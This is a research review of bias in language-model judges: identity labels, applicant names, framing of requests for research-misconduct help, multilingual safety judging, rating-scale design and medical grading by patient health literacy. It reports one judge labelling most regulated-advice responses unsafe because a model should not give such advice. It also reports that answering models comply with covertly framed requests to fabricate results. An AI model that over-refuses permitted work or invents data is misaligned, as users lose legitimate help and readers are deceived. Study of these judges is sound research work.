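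The experiment shows that this direction is enough to change scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove the note normally affects scores in the same way. For three other biases, they subtracted the direction from the hidden state, which moved the scores roughly 50% to 60% of the way back to their original distribution. They did not report this test for identity, so it is unclear whether the method could remove identity bias.

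Auditors could also use internal measurements to flag scores that may be biased. Xu and colleagues used the directions for all seven biases to predict when a note or rewrite would lower a score. On three new benchmarks, their predictor ranked a randomly chosen marked-down answer as riskier than a fairly scored one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that saw only the text. Auditors would need access to the judge's internal states, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

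### Identity that the judge infers

A judge may still have information about identity after labels are removed from the prompt. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could infer students' gender and first language from 5,592 school essays. GPT-4o also scored the essays from 1 to 6 in separate sessions.

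GPT-4o made a guess about the writer's gender for only about 8% of essays but nearly always made one about whether English was the writer's first language. Its language guesses were right 82% of the time on average, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate overall.

Yang and colleagues then used a regression to test whether scoring errors depended on the writer's first language and on whether GPT-4o had identified it correctly. The overall results give these average errors, in points on the six-point scale:

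| Writer | Language identified correctly | Language not identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.71 | 0.37 |

When GPT-4o correctly guessed a writer's language background, its scoring error was smaller for native speakers but almost twice as large for non-native speakers. The interaction between first language and correct identification was +0.502 points. It is unclear from the study whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low, so GPT-4o may have either overscored or underscored the non-native writers it correctly identified. Gender had little effect.

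The interaction was significantly positive for three of the six essay topics and significantly negative (−0.490) for one. Two thirds of the non-native writers' essays were about distance learning, so that topic strongly influences the overall result.

The study also cannot show that GPT-4o made the errors because it inferred a writer's first language. The essays it recognised as non-native probably contained more unusual phrasing, which it may weigh differently from human raters without inferring anything about the writer. A stated label could help separate these explanations. GPT-4o would be responding to the identity itself if adding "the writer's first language is Spanish" to an unchanged essay shifted its score, and to style if only a change in phrasing did.

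### Names in hiring, lending and medical triage

Names fall between stated and inferred identity, because they suggest a person's race and gender without stating them. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used names to test how 14 models allocated charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. If this reversal is general, an audit's format could determine which group appears to face bias.

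Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026). They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 pairs of first names and surnames. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four.

The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), compared with a difference of 0.090 in Lukk's study. In the rankings, the difference was close to zero.

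A non-significant result does not establish equal treatment, because a study that is too small could miss a real difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore tested for equivalence, as Dubois and colleagues suggest for graders. They checked whether an effect's whole 90% confidence interval lay within a margin fixed beforehand. The equivalence bound is the end of the interval farther from zero, which is the largest effect still compatible with the data by this standard.

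Vohra and Ravikiran set the margins at the sizes of Lukk's published effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. For ratings, the standard error was 0.023, so the bound was about 0.047 + 1.645 × 0.023 = 0.085. They report 0.084, presumably because they worked from unrounded figures.

| Comparison in hiring | Estimate | Equivalence bound | Margin | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
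| Rating, in points | +0.047 | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, original sample, in positions | +0.03 | 0.174 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, enlarged sample, in positions | +0.008 | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

Passing the test shows only that the effect is probably smaller than the published one. A rating advantage half that size remains quite plausible, especially since the estimate for lending was almost the same (+0.045). Vohra and Ravikiran also decided to enlarge the ranking sample after seeing the first result, which makes that test less rigorous than one planned in advance. In lending and triage, the ranking data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions.

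Another check tested whether the analysis could detect artificial penalties added to the triage rankings. It estimated a 0.50-position penalty at 0.48 and a 0.25-position penalty at 0.19. For penalties of 0.10 and 0.05, the sizes in dispute, the intervals included zero, so the analysis did not clearly detect them.

Some differences from Lukk's study could explain the missing reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed tied ranks, and part of the original effect may have come from forcing models to rank equal applicants in order. They also reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. Both effects were in the published directions, but both intervals included zero, so the rerun does not settle whether the reversal is specific to charitable aid.

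### Obvious tests and unequal applications

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names, the models ranked all four copies equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias, compared with only 2% of ranking requests in which the applications also differed in quality. Putting identical cases side by side therefore reveals little about how a model treats them separately.

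This could also help explain why gender and ethnicity labels had small effects in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, where each judge saw contrasting labels in one prompt. The judges may have been more cautious about race and gender than about education. This explanation is only a possibility, because it is unknown how well the older models could recognise such tests.

One of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks briefly produced a false finding. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants under one version. But the schedule that assigned names had put more of the Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01 points.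 The mix of cases had created the gap, as it had most of the raw gap in the 800-response example.

### How far the results carry over to safety judges

None of these label experiments asked a judge to decide whether a response was safe. The closest task is probably the yes-or-no hiring decision, in which a model sees one case and gives one verdict. Black applicants' success rate in that task was 0.2 percentage points lower than white applicants' (95% interval for the difference −0.5 to 0.2). This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on those five models' hiring decisions.

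Results from job applications are much weaker evidence about safety classifiers. Applications rarely discuss race or sexuality, whereas a question to a chatbot might begin "as a gay man". Some classifiers have learned to flag words for marginalised groups, so explicitly stating an identity could cause a false alarm where a name would not. The hate speech study in which nine models applied different thresholds to comments about different groups makes this more plausible, but its labels identified the group a comment was about rather than the author's group.

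Equal verdicts are not always the right goal. Advice about a medicine can be safe for most adults and dangerous for someone who says she is pregnant, so a judge should give different verdicts. Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked members of the communities the slurs target whether they would report posts containing a slur if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, scores from Perspective API, an automated toxicity filter, matched members' answers better when members assumed the author was an outsider.

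A filter like that could silence people who use the word about themselves. But members of the same community often disagreed about which posts to report (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21). For such posts, an auditor would need several human labels for each stated author identity before deciding whether a changed verdict was a mistake.

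## Experiments that change the framing of the question or of the judge's instructions

A user can make the same request bluntly or in harmless-sounding professional language, and the wording may influence a judge that reads the question along with the response. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts.

### Overt and covert requests for help with misconduct

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested how 16 language models respond to requests for help with research misconduct. It presented each of 270 scenarios in five framings. Four ask for help with the misconduct in increasingly subtle ways, and the fifth asks for honest help with the same problem.

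In one scenario, a training run stopped after 95 of 100 planned rounds. In the "Most Overt" version, the user asks whether they can calculate the last five results from the trend and put them in the table. In the "Most Covert" version, the user asks the model to work out the table's final row at round 100 to compare all methods at the same point. In the benign version, the user asks for an honest report of the 95 rounds.

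Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each of the 21,600 responses as compliance or refusal. GPT-5.5 labelled 79.4% of responses to the Most Overt requests as refusals, compared with 28.3% for the Most Covert ones. Three people also labelled about 200 responses per framing.

| Framing | The two judges agree | All three people agree | GPT-5.5 matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
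| Most Overt | 96.3% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Overt | 96.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Covert | 92.4% | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Most Covert | 96.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Benign | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The judges agreed on 96.3% of all responses, and least often on the Covert ones. Covertness alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Most Covert responses were easy for both judges and people to classify.

How the prompts were written may matter more. People wrote the Most Overt and Covert prompts, many of which ask for advice, such as how to present an unfinished run without weakening the paper. Claude Fable 5 then rewrote them as the Overt and Most Covert prompts, which usually ask for a finished piece of text. A response that supplies an invented table row has clearly complied, but advice is harder to classify because it can mix honest suggestions with ways to hide the problem.

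### Telling hard cases from a failing judge

A judge may do worse on one framing because the cases with that framing are hard for everyone, or because the judge handles that framing badly. Comparing the judge's errors with people's disagreements on the same cases can distinguish between these explanations.

People found the Most Overt and Covert responses about equally hard to judge, splitting two to one on 41 of 200 Most Overt responses and 45 of 197 Covert ones. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human majority on 25 of the Most Overt responses and 44 of the Covert ones. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the difficulty people had with the responses probably doesn't alone explain GPT-5.5's poor result on Covert prompts.

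Errors on cases where people were unanimous are also worth counting separately, which an auditor with the individual labels could do directly. If GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority only half the time when people split, it would differ from the majority on about 20 of the split Most Overt cases and 22 of the split Covert ones. That would leave about five errors on unanimous Most Overt cases and about 22 on unanimous Covert cases. GPT-5.5 could have made no errors on unanimous Covert cases only if it sided with the lone dissenter in 44 of the 45 splits.

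Comparing the judges with each other would miss most of this problem. They agreed on 92.4% of the Covert responses, but each matched the human majority on only about 77%, which implies that both gave the same wrong verdict on roughly 19%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 5%.

Meguimtsop and colleagues' main finding holds despite these errors. Even if every error exaggerated the difference between Most Overt and Most Covert requests, correcting them would reduce the 51-point gap in refusals by only about 16 points. The refusal rate for Covert requests is much less certain. It is 45.4% by GPT-5.5's labels, but if all the errors went in one direction, it could be as low as 23% or as high as 68% by human labels.

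The rate of missing verdicts also varied with framing. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable verdict on 7% of the Most Covert responses and 3% of the Overt ones.

None of this proves that the framing caused the judges' errors, because each framing produced different responses. A controlled experiment would pair the same response with two versions of the question. For example, a table row with invented results for round 100 answers both the Overt and the Most Covert request, and is equally dishonest in both cases. If the judge labeled it compliance after one question and refusal after the other, the framing would have changed the verdict.

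### What consistency shows without correct labels

Researchers often test judges without human labels by checking whether verdicts stay the same when the text changes but keeps its meaning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' translation test covered GPT-4o-Mini's responses to 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, and to 56 about overt harms such as violence and crime. The six judges evaluated them in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

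The judges agreed far more about overt harm than about regulated advice. On whether a response was safe, Krippendorff's alpha between judges ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French for overt harm. For regulated advice, it was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, which is no better than chance. The French and Farsi figures for regulated advice are identical on all six criteria, probably because of a copying error.

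Much of the disagreement about regulated advice may come from one judge's strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. If one judge flagged everything and the other five flagged nothing, pairs of judges would agree 67% of the time. In English, they agreed 74% of the time.

For overt harm, alpha fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, but pairs of judges gave the same verdict about 90% to 92% of the time in both languages. The lower alpha in Telugu may therefore reflect a more lopsided mix of verdicts, not more disagreement.

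The next table shows how often each judge gave the same safety verdict on a response in two different languages.

| Judge | Regulated advice and decisions | Overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 95% |
| Command-A | 99% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 94% |

GPT-4o-Mini was the most consistent judge of regulated advice and the least consistent judge of overt harm. Its perfect score on regulated advice means only that it gave every response the same label. It also generated those responses, so it may have judged them leniently.

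Inconsistency puts a lower limit on a judge's error rate. If two texts deserve the same verdict and get different ones, at least one verdict is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. Gemini's verdicts on regulated advice differed between languages about 12.8% of the time, so if the translations were accurate, its average error rate was at least 6.4%. Consistency doesn't limit how many errors a judge can make, because a judge that passes every response is perfectly consistent but misses all the harmful ones.

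A consistency score also doesn't show which verdict is wrong. In one case, Gemini flagged a Hindi translation for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. The Hindi verdict seems better, but the score would be the same if the verdicts were reversed.

An auditor also cannot tell from the score whether the judge favours one language. To find out, they need to count the changes in each direction, as with paired rewrites of dialect.

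Vishnubhotla and colleagues also rewrote each English response about regulated advice in ten ways, varying its tone, structure and confidence. Gemini gave the same safety verdict on two versions of a response only 78% of the time. But some of the rewrites made a recommendation more forceful or cautious. A confident judgment of someone's creditworthiness could be less safe than a tentative one, so not every changed verdict was a mistake.

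### Prompt versions as test items

Choi and colleagues' method, which treats four versions of a grading prompt as test items, uses a graded response model, an IRT model for scores with more than two levels:

$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $Y_{pj}$ is the score that text $j$ gets under prompt version $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the text's estimated quality. The threshold for a score of at least $k$ is $\beta_{pk}$, and $\alpha_p$ is the slope.

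The method has two phases. The first checks the judge's consistency without human ratings, and the second compares judges that pass with people.

| Phase | Metric | What it measures | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt consistency, $C_V$ | How much the spread of quality among texts with the same score varies between prompt versions | Below 0.1 |
| 1 | Marginal reliability, $\rho$ | Share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error | Above 0.7 |
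| 2 | Discrimination breadth ratio | Difference in estimated quality between the judge's top-scoring and bottom-scoring texts, divided by the same difference for people | Near 1 |
| 2 | Wasserstein distance | How far the judge's distribution of estimated quality is from the human one | Near 0 |

None of the seven judges met both phase 1 targets on every criterion. For news summaries, only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion passed. GPT-4o-mini's $C_V$ was 0.04 when it scored relevance but 0.92 when it scored factual consistency, so passing on one criterion is weak evidence of passing on another. In phase 2, the breadth ratio was above 1 for almost every combination, which means the judges' top and bottom scores were further apart in estimated quality than people's.

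Better instructions sometimes helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, detailed instructions lowered $C_V$ from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.01. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised $\rho$ to at least 0.90 for every judge on the three criteria tested, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

These metrics can miss a change in strictness. Suppose one version of the prompt lowers every score by one point, with no text already at the bottom of the scale. Texts that shared a score still share one, so $C_V$ does not change. Only the thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ move, and the quality estimates stay the same, so comparing those estimates with human ones would not reveal the change either.

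Choi and colleagues leave DIF for future work and suggest that it could capture biases such as a judge's preference for its own responses or for longer ones. To compare groups, an analyst could replace $\beta_{pk}$ with $\beta_{pk}+\delta_pG_j$, where $G_j$ is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. The model could not distinguish a penalty that is the same under every version from lower quality, but it could estimate how much the penalty differs between two versions. An analyst could then tell, without outside labels, whether rewording the instructions makes a bias larger or smaller.

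### The rating scale and the amount of detail

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences. They varied the rating scale and the amount of detail in the prompt, converted all scores to a scale from 1 to 7, and compared them with human ratings.

Changing the scale alone moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the effect came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read 0 as "neutral", although it was meant to be halfway between harmless and extremely toxic. Without that scale, changing the range moved the average by about 0.07 points.

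The prompt and scale also affected which judge seemed best. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people under four of the twelve combinations, but came ninth out of ten under two others.

In a second experiment, the models decided whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. They were 96.5% accurate on average, and more detailed instructions hardly changed that. But accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At average accuracy, the models would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones with the shortest prompt, compared with about 11 and 10 with the longest. A safety judge that changed in the same way would miss fewer harms and raise more false alarms, with almost no difference in accuracy.

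The order of the questions can also change a judge's threshold, as it did for several models in the hate speech study.

### The direction of the scale

Reversing a scale so that 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "very poor" should not affect a judge's assessment of a response. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. It also repeated the original prompt to measure how often the score changed by chance.

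On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 points. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell only about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Without the repeated prompt as a baseline, the two judges would have looked about equally sensitive to the direction of the scale.

Reversing the scale lowered exact agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30. When Kim and colleagues grouped one benchmark by the ability tested, safety was the second most affected. Checking a response against a source was the least affected, perhaps because the source leaves less room for interpretation. Exact agreement doesn't show whether scores rose or fell, so these results don't show whether the reversal made a judge stricter.

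One possible remedy is to average the scores from both directions of the scale. On a benchmark of preferences and safety, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 82.8% to 85.9%, but averaging two scores from the reversed scale worked about as well, so most of the gain apparently came from the reversed scale itself. In 20 comparisons, mixing directions never clearly beat both averaging two scores from the original scale and averaging two from the reversed scale.

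### Multiple-choice and open-ended responses

The format of the answering model's response can also change a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not simply agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
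| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Software read the multiple-choice answers directly, while a language-model judge scored the open-ended ones. The differences could therefore come from the answering models, the judge or both. To isolate the judge's effect, an auditor would need human labels for the open-ended answers.

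In another part of the study, Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### When a change affects groups differently

A change in the judge's instructions is uniform if it moves the log-odds of a flag by the same amount for every case. A uniform change leaves the odds ratio between groups the same, but it can still change the gap in percentage points. The table shows how the 800-response example changes under a new instruction that triples the odds of a flag.

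| Stratum | Reference group, before and after | Focal group, before and after | Gap, before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 5% → 13.6% | 10% → 25.0% | 5 → 11.4 |
| Borderline | 40% → 66.7% | 55% → 78.6% | 15 → 11.9 |
| Clearly harmful | 85% → 94.4% | 90% → 96.4% | 5 → 2.0 |

The gap in false alarms more than doubles, although the judge's DIF in logits does not change. In a live filter, the new instruction would block many more good answers for the focal group.

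Other changes depend on how harmful the case is. If judges read 0 as "neutral" on a scale from −3 to 3, harmless posts should be affected most. Suppose this raises the scores of harmless posts by 0.6 points and doesn't change the scores of toxic posts. The average rises by 0.54 points in a group where 90% of posts are harmless, and by 0.30 in a group where half are. The raw gap between the groups changes by 0.24 points, but the gap between equally harmful posts from the two groups stays the same.

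Comparisons between matched cases change only if the new instructions affect one group's cases more than equally harmful cases from the other group. Ambiguous cases could cause such a difference. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's second experiment, changing the amount of detail in the prompt changed 2.5% of all verdicts but 17.5% of those on ambiguous items. This gap is partly due to their definition, since they classed an item as ambiguous when the judges disagreed about it. Still, rewording the instructions will probably change more verdicts in a dialect whose posts are more often ambiguous.

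A change in rank suggests that a shift in scores was not uniform. On one benchmark, reversing the scale changed which AI system came first for two of Kim and colleagues' seven judges, which could not have happened if every score had moved equally. In Gringras's experiment, GPT-5.2 was the least likely to agree with users when the questions were multiple-choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely when they were open-ended. Random variation can also reorder systems with similar scores, so a change in rank does not prove that the shift was uneven.

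These experiments compared judges, prompts and AI systems, not groups of users. To find out whether new instructions affect two groups differently, an auditor can judge the same cases under both versions and fit

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{unsafe})=\beta_0+\beta_1H+\beta_2G+\beta_3V+\beta_4GV,$$

where $H$ and $G$ are again the expert harm level and the group, and $V$ is 1 for the new instructions. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the shift for the reference group, and $\beta_4$ is the extra shift for the focal group. If $\beta_4$ is zero, the new instructions have not changed the judge's DIF. The standard errors have to allow for each case appearing twice.

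## Medical safety grading and patients' health literacy

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. A patient with low health literacy may not know the name of their condition, or may leave out a symptom that a doctor would ask about.

The patient's wording is a judge's only evidence of health literacy. Researchers can signal low literacy by replacing technical terms with everyday words, loosening the question's structure, leaving out context, or having the patient say they are confused. None of these cues measures a real person's understanding, since a nurse in a hurry may write plainly and a confused patient may paste in terms from a lab report.

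### Why equal scores can be unfair

The judge should usually give the same verdict on two versions of a case that differ in dialect, but a difference in health literacy may change the best response. A good answer to a patient who struggles with medical language may be shorter, use simpler words and leave out some of the biochemistry.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical questions, gives its judge a checklist for each question. The checklist for a question on folic acid in pregnancy includes the standard dose, when to take it, and the vitamin's role in DNA synthesis. A woman who asks in plain words which pill to take needs the dose and timing, but probably not the explanation of DNA synthesis.

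A judge may mark down a plain response for omitting details the patient didn't need, or it may pass a pleasant, readable response that omits the warning signs. The second mistake is more dangerous for patients with low health literacy, because they are less likely to notice what is missing.

### The same questions in plain and technical words

Two medically trained members of the *MIRA* team wrote 60 low-risk questions in English and Chinese. GPT-5.4 then rewrote them to vary the style (formal or colloquial) and the health literacy that the wording suggests (high or low). Combining these versions with three question openings and three framings, such as citing a medical authority, produced 4,320 prompts.

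Five models answered every prompt, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the responses from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on several criteria. The main one was "underinformative simplification", meaning that a response leaves out facts the reader needs, such as thresholds, warning signs or next steps. Simple language alone was not supposed to raise this score. The table shows how the prompt's wording changed the scores, with positive numbers meaning worse responses.

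| Change in the prompt | Lost substance | Incompleteness | Lack of practical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low instead of high health literacy | +0.117 | +0.099 | +0.078 |
| Chinese instead of English | −0.145 | −0.154 | −0.113 |
| Colloquial instead of formal | −0.003 | −0.015 | −0.039 |

Low-literacy wording led to slightly worse scores for all five models, while casual style made almost no difference. The effect of low-literacy wording was about the same in both languages. Responses to Chinese prompts scored better overall, though Llama 3.3 70B did worse in Chinese.

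The models almost never avoided a question, and a manual check of 230 responses found no factual errors. A judge that checked only for errors or refusals would therefore have missed the whole difference.

The average difference is small, but individual responses changed more. GPT-5.4's score for lost substance was one point worse with low-literacy wording in 510 of 2,160 matched pairs, and at least two points worse in another 53. These pairs alone would raise its average by about 0.29 points. Yet no model's gap was above 0.19 in the formal-style comparisons, so many other pairs must have scored better with low-literacy wording. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the judge exactly matched human annotators' scores on only 82% of the responses they checked.

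Two of the pairs show how much the meaning of a lower score can vary. When asked about caffeine in pregnancy, GPT-5.4 told only the high-literacy user that low activity of a fetal enzyme slows the removal of caffeine. Leaving this out lowered the low-literacy answer's score by one point, although many patients would not miss the detail. When asked how to choose foods with a low glycaemic index, it gave only the high-literacy user the cutoff of 55. This omission lowered the score by two points and left the low-literacy user without practical information.

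The rewrites may also have removed information. The technical version of one question asks about the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire. A plain English version mentions only a "7-question checklist" about worry, and a plain Chinese version doesn't give the number of questions. A model might answer these less fully because it can't tell which questionnaire the user means. Real patients who don't know the name would have the same problem, but the model should then ask or name the likely questionnaire rather than stop simplifying.

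Xu and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told the models to keep the medical content the same however the user wrote. The average score for lost substance improved by 0.18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for Qwen3.6-Plus, but worsened by 0.05 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These averages combine both literacy levels, so they don't show whether the gap between the levels shrank.

### Reading level, formality and background knowledge

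An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025) introduced a test called SPQA, built from 350 health questions posted on Reddit, each with an expert's answer. GPT-4o rewrote each question in eight styles: four reading levels from elementary school to graduate school, a formal and an informal style, and imitations of a layperson and a medical expert.

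Ten open models answered the original questions and all the rewrites. GPT-4o then compared their responses with the expert's answer to the original question. The table shows correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the best model in each of four families.

| Answering model | Original | Elementary | Graduate | Layperson | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama3-70B | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
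| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Every style in the table did worse than the original, and the expert style did worst. Rahman and Lybarger found the same pattern in all ten models, with formal and specialised wording lowering scores more than simple and informal wording. In *MIRA*, by contrast, technical wording got better responses.

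Comparing the rewrites with each other is safer than comparing them with the originals, because GPT-4o had not altered the originals. Rewriting can lose details, as when a 364-word question about a mother's chronic pain became 96 words at elementary level, and a foot that surgeons had re-attached became a "hurt" foot. The model had less information to answer from, but the judge still compared its response with an answer to the full question.

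Human reviewers checked 120 rewrites and judged that 86.7% fully preserved the meaning, 12.5% partly preserved it and 0.8% did not. Because the measured effects are small, even this loss of meaning could matter. If the 13.3% of rewrites that lost some meaning each scored 0.3 lower, the average would fall by 0.04, which is as large as most of the drops for elementary wording.

The judge was also less reliable than in *MIRA*. Its scores correlated at 0.36 with those of medical students, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.47 on average. The test used 100 responses, about 12 per style, which is far too few to show whether the judge was harsher on some styles than others.

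### Simulated patients leaving hospital

A model has little chance to notice a patient's confusion from a single message. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated whole conversations between a doctor and a patient leaving hospital, based on 49 real discharge notes. GPT-4o-mini played patients with low or high health literacy and different education levels and emotional styles. Eighteen models each played the doctor, explaining matters such as the diagnosis, the medicines and when to return to hospital.

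DeepSeek-V3 judged the conversations and gave most models higher scores for clear language, empathy and teaching strategy when the patient had high health literacy. The scores for the accuracy and completeness of written discharge summaries hardly changed. Among six Qwen models, larger models tended to have a larger score gap between patients with high and low health literacy (r = 0.80), but the sample was small and the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

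The scoring instructions could have produced part of this gap. One of the three language criteria penalised repeated phrases and ideas. But a good doctor often repeats the main points to a patient who has trouble following, and asks the patient to say them back. A judge that followed the instructions would give the doctor a lower score for this.

Yao and colleagues checked the judge by asking a nurse and a physician which of two outputs they preferred in each of the 49 cases. The judge agreed with the clinicians 79.6% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.59), and the clinicians agreed with each other 85.7% of the time (kappa of 0.72). If both outputs in a pair came from conversations with the same simulated patient, this check could not detect a penalty for low literacy, because the penalty would lower both scores equally.

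The simulated patients also took a multiple-choice exam on what the doctor had told them. An answer key determines the scores, not a judge's opinion, but they still depend on how convincingly GPT-4o-mini can simulate a patient who doesn't understand something.

### Separating the answering model from the judge

All three studies change the patient's words, let a model write a new response, and have an automated judge score it. A gap in scores could mean that the response got worse, the judge scored it unfairly, or both.

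In *MIRA*, the judge's scores for lost substance were on average 0.17 points more favourable than human scores for the other companies' models, but only 0.04 points more favourable for GPT-5.4. This difference of about 0.13 is uncertain because the check included only 27 GPT-5.4 responses. But if the judge's error differed by that much between literacy levels, it could create the entire 0.12-point gap between them, or hide half of a true gap of 0.24.

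A crossed design can separate the two causes. The researcher collects one response to the plain message and one to the technical message, then pairs each response with both messages. The judge and a group of clinicians score all four combinations. Here are invented average scores out of 10, where higher is better.

| Patient's message | Response originally written for | Judge | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
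| Plain | Plain message | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Plain | Technical message | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Technical | Plain message | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Technical | Technical message | 8.0 | 8.0 |

An ordinary study has only the judge's scores in the first and last rows, and would report that patients who write plainly get responses that are 2 points worse. Let $J$ be the judge's score and $C$ the clinicians' score, with subscripts P for a plain message with its own response and T for a technical one. The gap then splits into a real difference in quality and a difference in the judge's error:

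$$J_P-J_T=(C_P-C_T)+\big[(J_P-C_P)-(J_T-C_T)\big]$$

With these numbers, −2.0 = −0.5 − 1.5. The responses to plain messages really are half a point worse, and the judge accounts for the other 1.5 points of the gap.

The mixed pairs show that the judge reacts to how the message is worded. When the plain response stays the same and the message changes from technical to plain, the clinicians raise their score by 1 point because the response now suits the reader, but the judge lowers its score by 0.5. A fair judge should raise its score here by as much as the clinicians do, whereas it should score paired dialect rewrites the same.

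For the same plain message, the clinicians rate the plain response 1.5 points higher than the technical one, but the judge rates the technical one 0.5 points higher. This would be especially harmful in training, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and so would teach the model to answer plain questions in technical language.

Clinicians are also an imperfect standard for this test. They can tell whether a response omits a warning, but they may overestimate how much of the response a patient will understand. It would be useful to also ask real patients questions about what they have read.

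In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer mental-health questions written in different styles and three small models judge the answers. Judging the same set of responses, OLMo 2 found advice to seek medical care more often for eighth-grade-level questions that lacked detail than for detailed ones at the same level. Qwen 2.5 found the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant.

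Since the responses were identical, the judges must have caused the contradiction. Without clinician scores, there was no way to show which judge was right. The judges agreed little with each other (average kappa 0.118), though stronger judges might agree more. Still, a significant gap in a single judge's scores is weak evidence about how an answering model treats patients.

### How researchers validate medical judges

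HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, is the best-known medical example of rubric grading. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks whether a response meets each one.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares HealthBench's judge with its physicians using macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. Agreement ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between models and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. In MedHELM, another medical evaluation, a panel of models also agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement).

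A judge can agree with a physician about as well as another physician does, but could still make most of its errors on plainly worded questions.

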